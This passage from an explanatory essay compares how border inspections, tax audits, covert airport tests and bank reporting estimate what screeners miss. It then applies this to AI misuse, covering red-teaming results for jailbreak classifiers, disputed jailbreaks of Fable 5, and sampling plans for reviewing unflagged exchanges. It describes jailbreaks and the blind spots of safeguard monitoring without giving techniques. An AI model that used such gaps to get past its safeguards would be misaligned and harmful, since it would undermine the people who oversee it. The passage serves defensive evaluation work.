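However, GAO doubted these estimates because inspectors did not always choose at random or search thoroughly. One inspector in Los Angeles watched two lines of passengers and always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, on the Mexican border, COMPEX left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of the travelers there. GAO also watched inspectors there glance over a car, apparently without questioning the occupants or running the required computer checks.

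Careless random inspections make a screener look better than it is. If officers in the earlier example had overlooked half of the violations in the random sample, they would have found five instead of ten. The estimated interception rate would have risen from 29 to 45 percent, and the ratio from 20 to 40. People should therefore not carry out random checks that measure their own performance.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which took over this work, later had a computer choose the cars, but the agency still used the results poorly. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) found that CBP's target for the interception rate was below the rate it was already achieving in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, so managers could meet the target without catching a larger share of violations. Officials had not reviewed the target since 2015, and the agency agreed to set a new one. CBP had also decided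 against random inspections of trucks because truck violations are rarer and each search takes longer, so a large enough sample would have held up trade.

The random inspections at land crossings stopped in March 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and had not resumed by February 2024. During those years the agency could not estimate how many violations it missed. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) adds that the department still has no systematic process for checking the reliability of the data behind its border statistics.

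### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some tax returns at random, under its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the formulas that score other returns for audit. The random audits let the IRS learn from returns it didn't already suspect. They also allowed Elzayn and colleagues to compare ways of selecting returns.

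Even random audits miss some undeclared income. Auditors will find undeclared wages in an employer's report, but cash income may leave no trace, so the IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors overlook. Random audits also burden people nobody suspects. In the 1990s, the IRS dropped a planned round of an earlier, more intrusive random audit program after criticism in Congress.

### Staged threats

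Airline bombers are so rare that a random sample of any practical size would contain none, so random checks are of little use against them. Airports instead use covert tests, in which undercover staff try to carry weapons or fake bombs through a checkpoint. Martonosi and Barnett describe 2003 tests at 15 US airports in which screeners repeatedly failed to detect weapons and explosives. In 2015, according to leaked results, testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

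A failure rate of 96 percent is strong evidence of a serious weakness, even from only 70 tests. If those tests were a fair sample of such attempts, the true rate was almost certainly above 85 percent. Covert tests can also help find the cause of a failure. After the 2003 tests, a member of Congress pointed out that metal detectors can't find plastic explosives, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

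The failure rate can't be used to estimate how many weapons passengers carry. If screeners found 2,000 guns a year and those were only 4 percent of the total, passengers would be carrying 50,000. But the testers hid their weapons and probably knew how checkpoints work, whereas a passenger who forgot about a gun hasn't tried to hide it. Screeners probably catch a much larger share of forgotten guns, so the true total would be far lower. The failure rate applies only to threats like the staged ones, and it doesn't measure how many terrorists are trying to board.

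Many programs run too few covert tests to measure failure rates precisely. GAO counted 213 tests at US land crossings from fiscal 2013 to 2018, and only seven of them tested radiation detection. Even if officers had passed all seven, the true failure rate could have been as high as 35 percent. CBP also left 135 of the 213 tests out of any combined analysis, so it could have missed a weakness that several crossings shared. CBP's testing staff replied that there were sometimes too few results to analyze, and that later tests with false documents had produced no new findings. According to HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in CBP's Covert Testing*, the inspector general found that CBP neither used its test results to fix vulnerabilities nor shared the lessons widely.

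### Following up later outcomes

Some screeners learn about their mistakes without looking for them. Card issuers, for example, learn of much of the fraud they miss from cardholders' complaints. Nobody complains to a bank about the money laundering it missed, so the bank depends on the authorities to tell it which of its reports were useful.

In the United States, the authorities mostly could not trace what banks' reports led to. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to report each year how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department asked had supplied those figures. The department said the agencies' data systems made it hard to connect the use of a report with the outcome of a case. FinCEN therefore could not give banks comprehensive feedback.

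The department has since surveyed its agencies on what they would need in order to record this information, and its second annual report contained more statistics. Better records would help banks see which of their reports are worth filing. These records would do less to reveal the laundering that banks miss, unless investigators also told a bank when they found a launderer it had never reported.

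A screener learns less from counting its successes than from following up outcomes. CBP also screens air travelers before they leave for the United States, and in fiscal 2015 it stopped about 22,000 people it considered high-risk. But FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs need better metrics, baselines* reports that the agency had no performance measures or baselines to judge whether these programs worked. If that number rose to 25,000, the cause could be better targeting, more travelers or more dangerous ones. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to develop performance measures. In testimony on sea containers, GAO also found that CBP had not peer-reviewed, tested or validated its targeting system.

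AI companies are more like the bank than the card issuer. The victim of a scam rarely knows whether an AI model wrote the message, and a user who got a dangerous answer won't report it. OpenAI learned of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only because the police released a name. Misuse that ends in a notorious crime may come to light this way, but most misuse probably won't.

### Attacks by paid testers

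AI companies can stage attacks far more cheaply than airports can. They call this red-teaming, and the testers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject.

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to testers who could get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

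| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Single classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Two stages, probe first (the final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is harder to beat than the others. If it were as vulnerable as the older design, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The difference between the final system and the two-stage system before it could easily be luck.

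The results also depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for that earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward program found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could also have a universal jailbreak that paid testers missed.

Anthropic tested Fable 5 in a similar way before its release. According to SC Media, a public reward program drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. In Anthropic's own automated tests of cyberattack tasks, 5.4 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no attacks succeed on more realistic ones. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organizations spent thousands of hours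 testing the new models without finding a universal jailbreak. However, Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that the UK institute had made early progress toward one.

Within days of Fable 5's launch, people disagreed about whether its safeguards had failed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Anthropic rejected a similar claim by one researcher. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

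Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a miss. Counting every forbidden question the model answers produces more misses than counting only the answers that make an attack easier. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that uses the second definition. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it gets the model to answer many forbidden questions.

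Rating misses this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it makes counts of misses hard to compare over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model find a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw. It would get the lowest rating now, because every scanner detects the flaw. A company that reports no serious misses should therefore also publish how many it rated as minor.

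### Why test results don't measure misuse

Red-teaming measures how well a safeguard resists the people who tested it. The number of harmful exchanges that get through also depends on how many people try:

harmful exchanges missed = harmful exchanges attempted × (1 − detection rate)

A safeguard that stops 99 percent of real attempts at misuse would miss one harmful exchange if there were 100 attempts and 10,000 if there were a million. Red-teaming does not estimate how many attempts there are, just as covert tests at airports do not estimate how many terrorists there are.

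The testers' one success in 198,000 attempts also doesn't show what share of real users' harmful requests the system stops. They averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably variations on the same idea. A success also required getting answers to at least six questions, while a malicious user may need only one. But real users may be less skilled, and many will stop sooner.

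Inviting outsiders to report jailbreaks, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, brings in ideas that staff may not have had. But a criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason not to report it, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing gets through.

### How many unflagged exchanges to read

To estimate real misuse, a company has to look at real traffic that its safeguards did not flag. Let p be the share of unflagged exchanges that are harmful, and n the number the company reads at random. The chance of seeing at least one harmful exchange is

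1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this reaches 95 percent at about n = 3/p.

| Harmful share of unflagged exchanges | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The relevant share is the proportion of unflagged exchanges that are harmful. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the safeguard catches 90 percent of the harmful ones, only about one unflagged exchange in 10 million is harmful, and the company would need the sample in the bottom row.

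At a minute each, three million exchanges would take 50,000 hours to read, which is a year's work for nearly 30 people. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one harmless exchange in 10,000 to be harmful, they would report about 300 false cases along with the three real ones, and someone would have to check them all. A more capable model could read the sample first and pass on only what looks suspicious. This would save reviewers most of the work, but the model might miss the same harmful exchanges as the classifier, especially if the company trained both on the same examples.

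The formula also works in reverse. If a company reads three million unflagged exchanges and finds nothing, the harmful share is probably below one in a million. A service with a billion exchanges a month could still have up to 1,000 harmful ones in that time. According to Kovacs, Anthropic said that a wider review of recent Fable 5 use found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. How reassuring this is depends on how many exchanges the review covered and how the company chose them. A review of 30,000 randomly chosen exchanges could rule out only a harmful share above about one in 10,000.

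### Sampling some exchanges more heavily

A company can find more harmful exchanges with the same effort by using stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. The classifier's score is an obvious way to form the groups, since exchanges just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those far below it. Suppose 100 million unflagged exchanges include 100 harmful ones, 80 of which are among the 5 million with the highest scores, and the company can review a million exchanges.

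| | Highest-scoring 5 million | Other 95 million |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 80 | 20 |
| Exchanges reviewed | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful exchanges found, on average | 14.4 | 0.02 |
| Exchanges that each reviewed one represents | 5.6 | 950 |

A random sample of one million of the 100 million exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average, so stratified sampling finds about 14 times as many. To estimate the total, the company multiplies each case it finds by the number in the bottom row. Bastani and colleagues used the same kind of weighting for Greece's border tests. Without this weighting, the company would greatly overestimate the harmful share, because it looked where misuse was most likely.

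The gain depends on the score, which is what the company is trying to check. A new kind of misuse that the classifier doesn't recognize will mostly be in the low-scoring group, where this sample would almost certainly find nothing. Finding one case there would raise the estimate by 950. The company can reduce this problem by also grouping by other features, such as subject, language, account age or unusual patterns of use. It still needs to review some cases in every group, for the same reason that Greece kept testing travelers from countries that looked safe.

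A company that stores past exchanges can also draw a new sample from them when it learns of a new kind of misuse. It can't do this for customers whose contracts forbid it from keeping their data. Unless those customers run the checks themselves, any estimate of missed misuse leaves them out, as COMPEX left out the pedestrians at San Ysidro.
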